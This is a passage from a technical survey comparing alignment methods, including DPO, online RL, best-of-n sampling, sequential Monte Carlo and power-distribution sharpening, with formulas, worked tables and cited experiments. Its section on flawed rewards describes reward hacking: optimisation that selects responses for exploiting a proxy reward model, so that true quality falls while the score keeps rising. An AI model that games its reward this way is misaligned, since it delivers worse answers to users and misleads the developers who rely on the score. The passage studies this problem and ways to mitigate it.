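The last term is the same for any two responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the difference between their rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses this to train the policy directly on the human comparisons, as if β log(π/p) were the reward model's score. Swamy and colleagues prove that DPO and the two-stage route have the same optimum under idealised conditions, including that the reward model and the policy can represent equivalent sets of functions and that the optimisation is exact.

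In practice the routes gave different results. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* tested them on summarisation, using open Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The offline version ran DPO on the human comparisons. The online version drew 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model trained on the same comparisons, and ran DPO on the best and worst. Both versions used the same training loss and settings, and the reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy. GPT-4o then judged the summaries against ones written by people.

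| Task and measure | Offline DPO | Online DPO, starting from the offline model |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, 1.4B model, win rate | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Summaries, 2.8B model, win rate | 54.9% | 59.4% |
| Two-word summaries, 1.4B model, win rate | 21.9% | 23.2% |
| Word overlap with a hidden reference, 1.4B model | 0.354 | 0.352 |

Extra training can't explain the gap on ordinary summaries. A second pass of offline DPO raised the 1.4-billion-parameter model only to 52.2%, while online DPO from the initial checkpoint reached 56.1% with no more steps than the first offline pass. Swamy and colleagues also tested other explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts used for online training hardly helped, which counts against the idea that redundant samples make the optimisation easier. Online training still improved on the offline model when all the comparisons came from a narrow set of responses.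 The separate reward model predicted held-out comparisons better than the policy's implied reward did, even though both had learned from the same data.

Their preferred explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. A network can learn a simple judge from a limited number of comparisons. RL then searches for a policy that is optimal for that judge, so the whole procedure covers only a small part of the space of possible policies. Offline training has to search the entire space with the same data. In support of this, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries about as well as a reward model of the policy's size.

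The last two rows of the table come from tests designed to remove the advantage that judging has over writing. In the first, the model writes only two words, which is hardly more complex than judging them. In the second, a summary is scored by its overlap with a hidden reference, so a judge would need to know the reference and could then simply write it out. Online training had almost no benefit in the first test and none in the second. These results fit the explanation well, but each test also changed other things. For example, the two-word task used comparisons made by GPT-4o instead of people, and very short outputs may leave less room for any method to improve.

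If the explanation is right, much of the benefit comes from the reward model and the policies that are optimal for it, and the model's own samples are mainly a practical way to find such a policy. A sampler that uses the same reward model targets the same kind of policy, so it should be able to get part of the benefit without changing the weights. The argument about information is weaker for RLVR, because the known answers may contain information the base model lacked, and each check brings some of it into training.

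## Selecting among samples with a reward: best-of-n and its relatives

Anyone who can sample from a base model and score its responses can bring its output closer to the reward tilt without training it. The methods for doing this differ in how closely they match the tilt and how much text they generate for each answer. All of them can favor bad responses if the score is flawed.

### Sampling whole responses

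Rejection sampling draws from the tilt exactly if the reward has a known maximum, r_max. It accepts each draw y from the base model with probability exp((r(y) − r_max)/β). The average number of draws per accepted response is exp(r_max/β)/Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's responses. A correctness checker has a maximum of 1, but a learned reward model usually has no known maximum. Setting r_max one point too high multiplies the number of draws by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 when β is 0.1. If r_max is too low, the sampler accepts all responses with rewards above it with the same probability, so it no longer draws from the tilt.

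A simpler rule accepts the first response whose reward reaches a threshold. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, call this rewind-and-repeat. If a share w of the base model's responses reaches the threshold, the rule needs 1/w draws on average.

Best-of-n fixes the number of draws in advance.

1. Draw n responses independently from the base model.
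2. Score each one.
3. Return the one with the highest score, choosing at random if there is a tie.

Best-of-n requires generating and scoring n responses for every answer delivered. The model can generate them in parallel, so the user doesn't necessarily wait n times as long.

### With a right/wrong checker, best-of-n is a reward tilt

With a perfect checker, best-of-n succeeds whenever any of its n responses is correct, so its success rate on a problem is pass@n, or 1 − (1 − s)^n, where s is the chance that a single response is correct. It chooses at random among equally scored responses, so the relative probabilities among correct responses, and among wrong ones, don't change. The resulting distribution is therefore exactly a reward tilt. A tilt multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(1/β), so we can find β from the change in those odds.

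| Success rate of base model | Best-of-16 | Matching β | Tilt with β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.9% | 0.35 | 60.0% |
| 5% | 56.0% | 0.31 | 88.7% |
| 20% | 97.2% | 0.20 | 97.4% |
| 50% | 99.998% | 0.09 | 99.3% |

At a success rate of 20%, best-of-16 multiplies the odds by 138, which matches a β of about 0.20. At 1% it multiplies them by only 17, which matches a β of about 0.35. So a given n doesn't match the same β on every prompt. Compared with the RL optimum at β = 0.20, best-of-16 does much less for hard problems and slightly more for easy ones. Best-of-n would need about 91 draws to reach 60% on the hardest problem in the table.

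GRPO has the same limit within a single step, but it can build on earlier steps, whereas best-of-16 always samples from the base model.

With a checker, the sampler can also stop at the first correct response, up to a limit of 16. This gives the same distribution as best-of-16 but needs fewer draws, an average of 4.9 at a 20% success rate and 14.9 at 1%.

### Graded scores

When scores are graded, best-of-n depends only on their ranking, while the tilt also depends on the size of the differences between them. Suppose a base model gives a poor, fair or good response with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%. The table compares best-of-4 with the tilt at β = 1 under two sets of scores that rank the responses in the same order.

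| Response | Base model | Best-of-4 | Tilt, scores 0, 1, 2 | Tilt, scores 0, 1, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 30% | 0.8% | 11.2% | 0.01% |
| Fair | 60% | 64.8% | 61.1% | 0.07% |
| Good | 10% | 34.4% | 27.7% | 99.9% |

Best-of-n is still the exact tilt for a different reward. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) shows that, if no two responses have the same score, this reward is the logarithm of the response's quantile, the share of base responses that score no higher. The matching β is 1/(n − 1). For example, best-of-16 makes a response at the 90th percentile 3.3 times as likely as under the base model, and the highest-scoring response 16 times as likely.

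No response can become more than n times as likely, because best-of-n can return only a response that appears among the n draws. This limits the KL divergence from the base model. Beirami and colleagues prove that log n − (n − 1)/n, which many papers used as the exact divergence, is only an upper bound. For n = 16 the bound is 1.84, but the true divergence in the 20% problem above is 1.44. If the base model answers a question correctly half the time, the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when every response is so unlikely that the n draws almost never include the same one twice.

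The divergence of best-of-n from the base model can't exceed log n, so exactly reproducing a policy with a divergence of 50 would take at least e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, draws. Matching the policy's average reward could take far fewer, since some of its divergence may be unrelated to the reward.

Beirami and colleagues also show that best-of-n beats a fresh base response in at most n/(n + 1) of comparisons judged by the same reward, or 94% for n = 16. If all scores differ, rewind-and-repeat can reach the same win rate with 8.5 draws on average and a KL divergence of 2.14. It therefore uses less computation than best-of-n but moves further from the base model.

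### When best-of-n approaches the RL optimum

Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024) make the theoretical case that best-of-n approximates RL with graded rewards in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*. They compare best-of-n with the policy that has the highest average reward within a fixed KL limit, which is a reward tilt. Their proof makes the strong assumptions that the model draws each of its m tokens independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum of separate scores for the tokens.

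Suppose responses are m tokens long, the KL budget is δ per token, and n = exp(mδ). As m grows, the token frequencies in the best-of-n response approach those of the tilt, so its average reward per token approaches the tilt's too. Yang and colleagues also prove that a policy within the KL budget must be close to the tilt if its average reward is close to the tilt's. Together, these results imply that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the tilt, divided by m, goes to zero. The total divergence could still grow, but more slowly than m.

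The required n also grows exponentially with length. For a 500-token response, a budget of 0.01 per token requires about 148 draws, and a budget of 0.1 requires 5 × 10²¹.

Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, relax the first assumption and obtain the same limit with the same n. Their model chooses each token based on a limited stretch of earlier text, which is closer to how a language model works. The reward is a sum of scores for neighbouring stretches. It could represent a penalty for repetition, but it doesn't fit a mathematics checker, which judges the final answer as a whole.

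They also show that, for a single choice from a continuous range, best-of-n equals the tilt exactly only if the reward's distance below its maximum follows an exponential distribution with mean (n − 1)β. Rewards needn't have that distribution, but the mismatch may often be small. In numerical checks with randomly generated distributions over more than 1,000 outcomes, Yang and colleagues found that the KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum was at most 0.01 for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outcomes, the divergence was below 0.5.

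Soft best-of-n removes the dependence on ranking by drawing n responses and picking one at random, with probability proportional to exp(r/β). According to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), its KL divergence from the tilt shrinks in proportion to 1/n. It can still choose only from the responses drawn, so with 16 draws its success rate on the 1% problem can't exceed 14.9%, whatever the value of β.

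### Selecting partial responses

Best-of-n finishes every response, even one that went wrong in its first line. Sequential Monte Carlo instead selects among partial responses during generation. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that works roughly as follows.

1. Start K responses and extend each by one token.
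2. Estimate a look-ahead value for each partial response, which is the average of exp(r/β) over the ways the base model might finish it.
3. Give each partial response a weight equal to its new value divided by its value before the extension.
4. Draw K partial responses from the current set in proportion to their weights, with replacement. This copies promising ones and drops most of the weak ones.
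5. Repeat until the responses are complete, using the true reward in place of the estimate at the last step, then pick one in proportion to its final weight.

Sequential Monte Carlo has to generate the text of K responses and compute the look-ahead estimates, but it can need much less computation than best-of-n to reach the same success rate. Suppose a solution has three stages and the base model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the problem 2.7% of the time. Best-of-8 succeeds 20% of the time. Sequential Monte Carlo with eight partial responses succeeds 84% of the time if its look-ahead estimates perfectly identify mistakes after each stage.

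In practice, look-ahead values are much less reliable, because computing one exactly would require every possible continuation. Zhao and colleagues train an additional network to estimate them, so the method requires training even though the base model's weights stay fixed. Because the last step uses the true reward, the procedure approaches the same distribution as K grows even if the estimates are poor, but it needs a larger K to get close. Zhao and colleagues tested the method on undesirable text for safety work, reviews with a chosen sentiment and filling gaps in text, so their results don't show how well it would work on long mathematical solutions.

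### When the reward is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that they select for the score, which may be wrong. Suppose quality and scoring error are independent, with normal distributions of equal spread. A response that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point above average in quality. Responses with higher scores are still better on average.

Selection can also make responses worse. If one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the top score because of a flaw in the reward model, best-of-16 returns a bad response 1.6% of the time and best-of-1,000 does so 63% of the time. Beyond some point, drawing more samples makes the answers worse. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) cites a theoretical result that best-of-n over-optimises when n is large and the reward model's error stays fixed.

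RL has the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes an early experiment that compared best-of-n and RL on the same imperfect reward. Human judgements were too expensive, so Gao et al. replaced them with those of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They used its judgements to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy against a proxy, using either best-of-n or RL, and treated the gold model's score as the true reward. The RL runs used PPO, mostly without a KL penalty.

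Under both methods, the gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold scores well:

best-of-n: d × (a − b × d)

RL: d × (a − b × log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and on the size of the proxy model. Gao and colleagues fitted the best-of-n formula on runs with n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions for n up to 60,000, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10.

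How RL compares with best-of-n depends on whether the two are matched on KL divergence or on proxy score. RL needed far more KL divergence both to raise the gold score and to lower it, so best-of-n was ahead at a small KL divergence but also began to decline sooner. When Gao and colleagues compared the methods at the same proxy score, the results were much more similar. RL's gold score was slightly lower at first but peaked higher.

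The comparison at equal KL is hard to interpret because a policy can move away from the base model in ways that don't affect the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare how strongly different methods optimise. Adding a KL penalty to RL raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but didn't measurably improve the gold score, so its effect resembled stopping earlier. They caution that this result may depend on the training settings. The policies are much weaker than current models, so the position of the peak may not carry over.

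Recent work focuses on limiting the harm selection can do. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value of best-of-n from logged responses and uses the estimate to choose n. Its cautious rule maximises a lower confidence bound on the improvement over the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) judges methods by win rate instead of average true reward. It finds that best-of-n can still select responses for exploiting the reward model (reward hacking), and proposes a variant that provably avoids this.

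*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks all responses correctly is always optimal for best-of-n, but can produce worse results in RL than a less accurate one. Part of the reason is that best-of-n needs only the ranking, while RL updates usually depend on the score differences too. If a reward model ranks responses perfectly but gives them nearly equal scores, RL may improve the language model very slowly. A comparison of best-of-n and RL that uses a single reward model can therefore favour either method.

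### How many samples one RL response is worth

A more recent paper, *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026), quantifies the tradeoff between sampling and RL, though for image generators rather than language models. It compares Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a version trained by a form of GRPO to follow prompts accurately. The test uses 398 new prompts, and an image counts as correct only if two automatic judges both accept it.

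With a perfect picker, which always finds a correct image if there is one, it took 7.5 base images to match one RL image. Nobody could deploy this picker, because it uses the judges' verdicts. When an off-the-shelf vision-language model picked the best of 16 base images, its choice scored 9.3 percentage points below a single RL image. People who checked the images found smaller gaps of 5.5 and 6.5 points.

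The average combines types of prompt with very different results. About four fifths of the prompts didn't specify a position, and on these a person looking through up to three base images found a correct one about as often as a single RL image was correct. On prompts that did specify a position, such as one object to the left of another, a person found a correct image among eight base images in 52% of cases, while a single RL image was correct in 92%.

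The measured gap also depended on the judge. A detector similar to the RL reward rejected more correct images from the base model than from the RL model, which exaggerated RL's advantage. A vision-language judge similar to the picker accepted more of the picker's mistakes and showed no gap. Text comparisons that use learned judges could have the same problem, but checking against a known final answer largely avoids it.

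Bhatnagar calculates that the compute saved by not using best-of-16 would offset 1,000 GPU-hours of RL training after about 134,000 prompts. These figures apply to one image model and one kind of task, so we can't use them to determine how many samples an RL response is worth in mathematics.

### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

Developers can avoid drawing n responses to every prompt by training a model to produce, in a single draw, responses similar to those best-of-n selects. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) found that fine-tuning on the best responses alone used data inefficiently and brought only a marginal improvement, so its own method also trains the model on the contrast between the best and worst responses. *The Best of N Worlds* (2025) describes another method, variational best-of-n, which estimates the cumulative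 distribution of rewards and updates the policy accordingly.

Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) introduced *BOND*, which trains a model to match the best-of-n distribution by minimising a weighted sum of the KL divergences in both directions between the two. They tested it on summarisation and on Google's Gemma models.

Distilling best-of-n into a model by minimising the reverse KL divergence from best-of-n is the same as RL with a KL penalty and a transformed reward. The transformed reward is the log of the response's quantile, and the penalty coefficient β is 1/(n − 1).

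Training can also repeat the process. *BOND* uses a moving anchor, so each round imitates best-of-n applied to a recent version of the model instead of the original. If the imitation were perfect, two rounds of best-of-16 would give best-of-256, because each candidate in the second round would already be the best of 16. On the 1% problem, the success rate would rise to 14.9% after one round and 92.4% after two. A sampler with fixed weights would need 256 draws per answer to match the second figure. Real imitation is imperfect, but this example shows how training could reach distributions that would take too many draws to sample directly.

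If users will still run best-of-n after training, the model needs only one good response among the n, so keeping its responses varied may help more than improving each one. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that RL designed for this use gave a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model higher best-of-n accuracy on mathematics than fine-tuning on responses selected by best-of-16 did.

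*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compares RL with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own responses that pass a checker. Both methods used the same prompts, checker and limit on response length, with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model and a counting task. The fine-tuning settings were chosen through a 27-run search, while GRPO, the RL method, used an existing recipe unchanged. GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 percentage points higher on held-out problems.

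For a right/wrong reward, the accepted responses are exact samples from the filtered model, which is the limit of the reward tilt as β goes to zero. GRPO and fine-tuning on accepted responses can therefore share a target and still produce models of different quality, plausibly because GRPO also uses failed responses and repeatedly samples from the improving model. A sampler that drew from the target directly wouldn't have to learn it from examples, so GRPO's lead over this kind of fine-tuning isn't evidence against sampling itself.

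## The power distribution: sharpening a model by its own probabilities

Best-of-n and its relatives usually rely on a score from outside the base model. The power distribution uses the base model's own probabilities instead. It raises the probability of every whole response to a power α and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

p_α(y | x) = p(y | x)^α / Σ p(y′ | x)^α

The sum runs over all possible responses y′. At α = 1, the formula gives the base model's distribution. A larger α increases the ratios between the responses' probabilities without changing their order. If one response is ten times as likely as another under the base model, it is 100 times as likely at α = 2 and 10,000 times as likely at α = 4, the value that Karan and Du use for reasoning tasks. As α grows without limit, the probability of the single most likely response approaches 1.

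### The same distribution as an RL optimum

Sampling from the power distribution doesn't involve a reward, but RL with one particular reward has the same solution. Let the reward for a response be its log-probability under the base model, r(y) = log p(y). Before rescaling, the reward tilt is then

p(y) × exp(log p(y)/β) = p(y) × p(y)^(1/β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

So the exact optimum of RL with this reward and a KL penalty of strength β is the power distribution with α = 1 + 1/β. A β of 1 gives an α of 2, and a β of 1/3 gives an α of 4. Huang, Block and colleagues derived this optimum in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) and call the log-probability a self-reward because it comes from the model itself. Tomihari and Sato point out in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) that Karan and Du's sampler targets the same distribution.

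RLVR has a different target. Its right/wrong reward gives all correct responses the same weight, however unlikely they are, while the power distribution gives more weight to likelier responses. The two targets coincide only if, under the base model, all correct responses are equally likely and all wrong responses share a single lower probability. The identity puts RLVR and sharpening in the same formula, with only the reward differing, so it doesn't show that ordinary RL is sharpening.

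### Whole responses and single tokens

Low-temperature sampling also raises probabilities to a power, but it does this separately for each next token. Karan and Du say that people often mistake the result for the power distribution. In an example adapted from theirs, each response has two tokens. If the first is a, only one token can follow, and if it is b, three equally likely tokens can follow.

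| Response | Base model | Power distribution, α = 2 | Temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, only continuation | 0.40 | 0.571 | 0.308 |
| b, first continuation | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| b, second continuation | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.231 |
| b, third continuation | 0.20 | 0.143 | 0.231 |

The power distribution squares the probabilities of the four whole responses, which gives 0.16 for the one that starts with a and a total of 0.12 for the three that start with b. After normalizing, 57% of responses start with a. A temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 instead, which gives 0.16 and 0.36, so only 31% of responses start with a. The most likely response is therefore rarer at low temperature than under plain sampling, where it appears 40% of the time. Greedy decoding never produces it, because b is the more likely first token.

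Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the difference as a single factor. Let q_s(z) be the base model's probability of the continuation z once it has generated the token s. Under the power distribution, the weight of s as the next token is

p(s)^α × Σ q_s(z)^α

where the sum runs over all continuations. Low-temperature sampling uses only the first factor. In the example, the second factor is 1 for a and 3 × (1/3)², or 1/3, for b.

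The second factor measures how widely the probability is spread over the continuations. The standard measure of this spread is the Rényi entropy of order α:

H_α(q) = log(Σ q(z)^α) / (1 − α)

H_α is easier to interpret as exp(H_α), an effective number of continuations. If N continuations are equally likely, the effective number is N, and if a few of them dominate, it is lower. The second factor equals this number raised to the power −(α − 1), so the power distribution divides each token's low-temperature weight by its effective number of continuations to the power α − 1. Since b has three equal continuations, its weight is divided by 3 at α = 2 and by 27 at α = 4. Karan and Du proved a version of this result for an extreme pair of tokens, and Tomihari and Sato extended it to any two candidates. The power distribution and low-temperature sampling agree when every candidate token has the same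 effective number of continuations, which is always true at the last token.

Karan and Du argue that this preference for tokens with few but likely continuations helps with reasoning. A wrong step can have a high probability because many continuations follow it, even though each is unlikely. But the same preference also penalises a good step that can continue in many good ways. Suppose b starts a correct method that can be written in three ways, and a starts a wrong method that can be written in only one. Plain sampling then chooses the correct method 60% of the time, low temperature 69% and the power distribution 43%.

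No rule that uses only the next-token probabilities can reproduce the power distribution. If b had a single certain continuation instead of three, the first-token probabilities would still be 0.4 and 0.6, but the probability of a under the power distribution would fall from 57% to 31%. A rule that uses only 0.4 and 0.6 would give the same answer in both cases. Computing the missing factor exactly would require considering every possible continuation, which is infeasible for ordinary responses.

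A sampler can estimate the factor instead, because the factor equals the average of q_s(z)^(α−1) over continuations generated by the base model. This requires extra generation for every candidate token, and the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose one continuation has a probability of 1% and a million others share the remaining 99% equally. At α = 2, that one continuation accounts for 99% of the average, but a sampler that draws ten continuations has a 90% chance of missing it, which makes the estimate about a hundred times too small.

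Another option is to generate tokens with a rule that needs little computation and correct the result with importance weights. Tomihari and Sato prove that the weights at a given step are constant only if the rule's next-token probabilities equal those of the power distribution. Otherwise the weights vary, and their variation can build up over a long response. Practical samplers therefore use much more computation than ordinary decoding and still only approximate the power distribution.

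### When sharpening raises accuracy

Even a perfect sample from the power distribution is useful only if likely responses tend to be good. To make this condition exact, let R(α) be the average reward under the power distribution for one prompt, where the reward r is now an outside measure such as correctness.

1. The logarithm of p_α(y) is α log p(y) − log Z_α, where Z_α is the sum that rescales the distribution.
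2. The derivative of log Z_α with respect to α is the average of log p under the power distribution, written E_α[log p].
3. The derivative of p_α(y) is therefore p_α(y) × (log p(y) − E_α[log p]). Responses that are likelier than this average gain probability, and the others lose it.
4. Multiplying by r(y) and summing over all responses gives dR/dα = E_α[r log p] − E_α[r] × E_α[log p].

The right-hand side is the covariance of reward and log-probability under the power distribution. Tomihari and Sato give this result for any reward. If the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the covariance becomes

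s(1 − s) × (mean log p of correct responses − mean log p of wrong responses)

where s is the accuracy and both means are taken under the power distribution at the current α. A little more sharpening helps with a problem exactly when its correct responses have the higher mean log-probability. The next table applies the formula for p_α to three invented problems. It also shows the reward tilt at β = 0.2, which multiplies the odds of a correct response by 148 on every problem.

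| Base model's probabilities | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 4 | α = 8 | Reward tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct 0.5; wrong 0.3 and 0.2 | 50% | 66% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| Correct 0.3; wrong 0.5 and 0.2 | 30% | 24% | 11% | 2% | 98% |
| Correct 0.3; wrong 0.4 and thirty of 0.01 each | 30% | 36% | 24% | 9% | 98% |

On the first problem, the most likely response is correct, and sharpening works almost as well as a reward once α is large. On the second, the base model gives a wrong answer more probability than the correct one, so accuracy falls to 11% at α = 4, while the reward tilt raises it to 98%. No value of α above 1 improves accuracy. The third problem shows that the covariance can change sign. Mild sharpening raises accuracy by removing the thirty scattered wrong answers, but further sharpening shifts probability to the remaining wrong answer, which is more likely than the correct one.

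A benchmark average can hide these differences. If half the problems are like the first and half are like the second, moving from α = 1 to α = 4 raises average accuracy from 40% to 49%, even though the model becomes much less likely to solve half the problems.

Huang and colleagues tested how often real problems resemble the first row, using seven models, most of them small open ones, and six sets of problems in mathematics, logic and science. For each problem, they drew up to 50 responses at a temperature of 1 and kept the one with the highest log-probability. This is best-of-n with the self-reward as the score, so it moves probability in the same direction as the power distribution without matching it. It beat plain sampling for every combination of model and problem set. With every model, it also beat greedy decoding on at least one problem set, but not on all of them. Accuracy usually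 stopped improving after 10 or 20 responses, and sometimes fell as more were drawn. One cause was a weak model whose probabilities were a poor guide to correctness.

Huang and colleagues also found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones in every combination they examined. This evidence is limited because it pools responses to different problems. A model's responses to easy problems may have higher log-probabilities and also be correct more often, which would produce the same pattern even if likelihood and correctness were unrelated within each problem. The selection experiment tests the covariance condition more directly because it compares responses to the same problem.

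Tomihari and Sato checked the condition in two artificial cases. In the first, a network with random weights, power sampling raised the average log-probability of the tokens from −13.4 to −12.4, but accuracy on mathematics problems stayed at zero. In the second, they gave a trained model's responses made-up rewards that mixed log-probability with random numbers in varying proportions. The gain from power sampling grew roughly in line with the covariance and was negative when the covariance was negative. Since the covariance rule is a mathematical identity, this mainly confirms that the approximate sampler behaved as the theory predicts.

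### The bias towards short responses

Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so a particular long response is usually far less likely than a particular short one. Plain sampling can still produce mostly long responses because there are so many of them. Under the power distribution, their number makes up for less of their low individual probability. Suppose a model answers directly 10% of the time, using one of ten equally likely wordings, and reasons first the other 90%, producing one of a million equally likely texts. At α = 2, the share of direct answers rises from 10% to 99.9%. If direct answers are right 40% of the time and reasoned answers 90%, accuracy falls from 85% to 40%.

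Low temperature can have the opposite effect. If the first token determines whether the model answers directly, a temperature of 0.5 reduces the share of direct answers from 10% to about 1%, because it squares the probabilities of the two options, 0.1 and 0.9, and rescales them to sum to 1, regardless of how many texts can follow each.

Huang and colleagues saw the length bias when they sampled responses from OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to GSM8K, a set of elementary-school mathematics problems, and selected the most likely response to each problem. Drawing more samples lowered accuracy, because this selection favoured short responses that left out useful reasoning steps.

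An obvious remedy is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, selecting by this average generally improved accuracy more than selecting by the total. Majority voting, which chooses the most common final answer, also generally improved accuracy more than selecting by the total. It adds together the probabilities of different routes to the same answer, so it would also avoid the earlier problem with b's three continuations, which all lead to one answer.

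The average log-probability is also flawed, because adding very predictable text, such as a repeated sentence, can raise it. Using it as the reward in RL changes the exponent at the optimum to 1 + 1/(β × length), which differs between responses. With β = 1/3, the exponent is 1.3 for a response of ten tokens but only 1.006 for one of 500 tokens, so the long response is hardly sharpened. To give 500-token responses an exponent of 4, β would have to be about 0.0007.

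### How a model can improve without new information

Sharpening uses only the base model, so it can't add information about which answers are right. This follows from the data-processing inequality: processing data can't increase the information they contain about something else. Huang and colleagues argue that a model can still improve by training on its own outputs because it has "hidden knowledge" that ordinary sampling doesn't reach. They attribute the improvement to computation rather than new information. Similarly, 8,633 determines its prime factors, 89 and 97, but finding them still takes computation.

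A model can compute the probability of a given response in one pass, but finding the most likely response is intractable in the worst case. On the first problem in the accuracy table, a single sample is correct half the time, while a procedure that finds the most likely response is always correct. Both use only the information in the base model's distribution. On the second problem, the same procedure is always wrong. The argument therefore explains how sharpening can improve accuracy, but whether it does still depends on the covariance.

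Huang and colleagues then studied how to train a model to produce its own most likely response directly. Training only has to raise that response's probability above one half. Each of its tokens then also has a probability above one half, given the tokens before it, so greedy decoding chooses every one of them. In the two-token example, the most likely response has a probability of 0.40, and greedy decoding misses it. If training raised that probability to 0.57, its value in the power distribution at α = 2, greedy decoding would find it.

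They also proved a limit on how few samples this can take when a method works by sampling responses and reading off their probabilities. In the worst case, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to 1/p(y*), averaged over prompts, where y* is the most likely response. This quantity is 2.5 for a response with a probability of 0.4, and 10²³ for a 500-token response with a probability of 10⁻²³. A looser version of the theory accepts any response whose log-probability is close to the maximum, which makes the requirement much easier to meet. RL that deliberately explores can also avoid the limit for some families of models with a simple structure.

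Huang and colleagues suggest that the requirement may be mild in practice, since models often produce a correct response within 50 attempts. But that is evidence about the total probability of all correct responses, not the probability of the most likely one.

Training can also proceed in rounds, with each round's model providing the reward and the KL reference for the next. If every round reaches its optimum, the exponents multiply, so three rounds at α = 2 give α = 8. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability too thinly. Under the paper's assumptions, the effect of this poor start shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. However, the paper defines failure as giving a probability of one half or less to the model's own top response, so a model can succeed by becoming confident in a wrong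 answer, as it would with more rounds on the second problem in the accuracy table.

### Training a model to match the power distribution

Drawing from the power distribution takes a lot of compute, but a developer can do most of the computation once by training a model on the samples. Huang and colleagues tried a related method, fine-tuning two small models on the most likely of 50 responses to each prompt. In all four combinations of model and task, the trained model's accuracy under plain sampling was higher than the original's under greedy decoding, by 2% to 19%. These figures probably overstate the gain, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations where selecting the most likely response had already worked well and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

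Tomihari and Sato trained a model directly on approximate samples from the power distribution. They call the method power self-distillation because the base model generates the data it then trains on. Their main experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model.

1. They took 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset, leaving out the 500 test problems known as MATH500.
2. For each problem, they generated a response with Karan and Du's power sampler at α = 4. They didn't check the answers or remove wrong ones.
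3. They fine-tuned the base model to predict the tokens of these responses, using small trainable additions to its weights and three passes through the data.
4. They tested the new model on MATH500 with four random seeds.

Fine-tuning on samples minimises the forward KL divergence and RL minimises the reverse, but with enough data and a flexible enough model, both have the same optimum. The next table shows accuracy and the average log-probability per token under the original base model.

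| Model and decoding | Accuracy | Average log-probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| Base, plain sampling | 50.8% | −0.316 |
| Base, temperature 0.25 | 68.3% | −0.061 |
| Base, power sampling | 71.4% | −0.077 |
| Distilled, plain sampling | 64.3% | −0.089 |
| Distilled, temperature 0.25 | 72.2% | −0.043 |

With plain sampling, the distilled model achieved about two thirds of the gain from power sampling, using only as much compute as ordinary generation. Lowering its temperature sharpened it a second time and brought it within 0.8 points of power sampling, which is about as much as results vary between seeds. Generating the training responses took more than a day for each model and dataset, while fine-tuning on them took less than an hour on one GPU.

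Low temperature alone produced 17.5 of the 20.6 points that power sampling gained. It also gave a higher average log-probability per token than power sampling but lower accuracy, so this average doesn't reliably rank decoding methods by accuracy. The power sampler uses a different quantity, the log-probability of the whole response.

Results for other models and tasks varied. On MATH500, distillation raised the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B from 41.0% to 63.1% with plain sampling, but raised Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini only from 44.9% to 47.0%. On HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems, training on at most 420 other problems raised the three models' accuracy by 8.5 to 9.9 points. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions with four options each, Qwen2.5-Math-7B went from 10.0% to 27.5%. Random guessing would score 25%, so the base model probably often failed to give a usable answer,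 and distillation may mainly have fixed that.

Tomihari and Sato also prove that a student close enough to the power distribution must keep most of that distribution's gain. For a right/wrong reward, the student's accuracy can't differ from the power distribution's by more than the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of responses. This guarantee is weak for long responses. The version based on KL divergence places no limit on the difference in accuracy once the divergence reaches 2, which for a 500-token response is an average of only 0.004 per token. The measured accuracies are therefore better evidence of the method's success than the guarantee.

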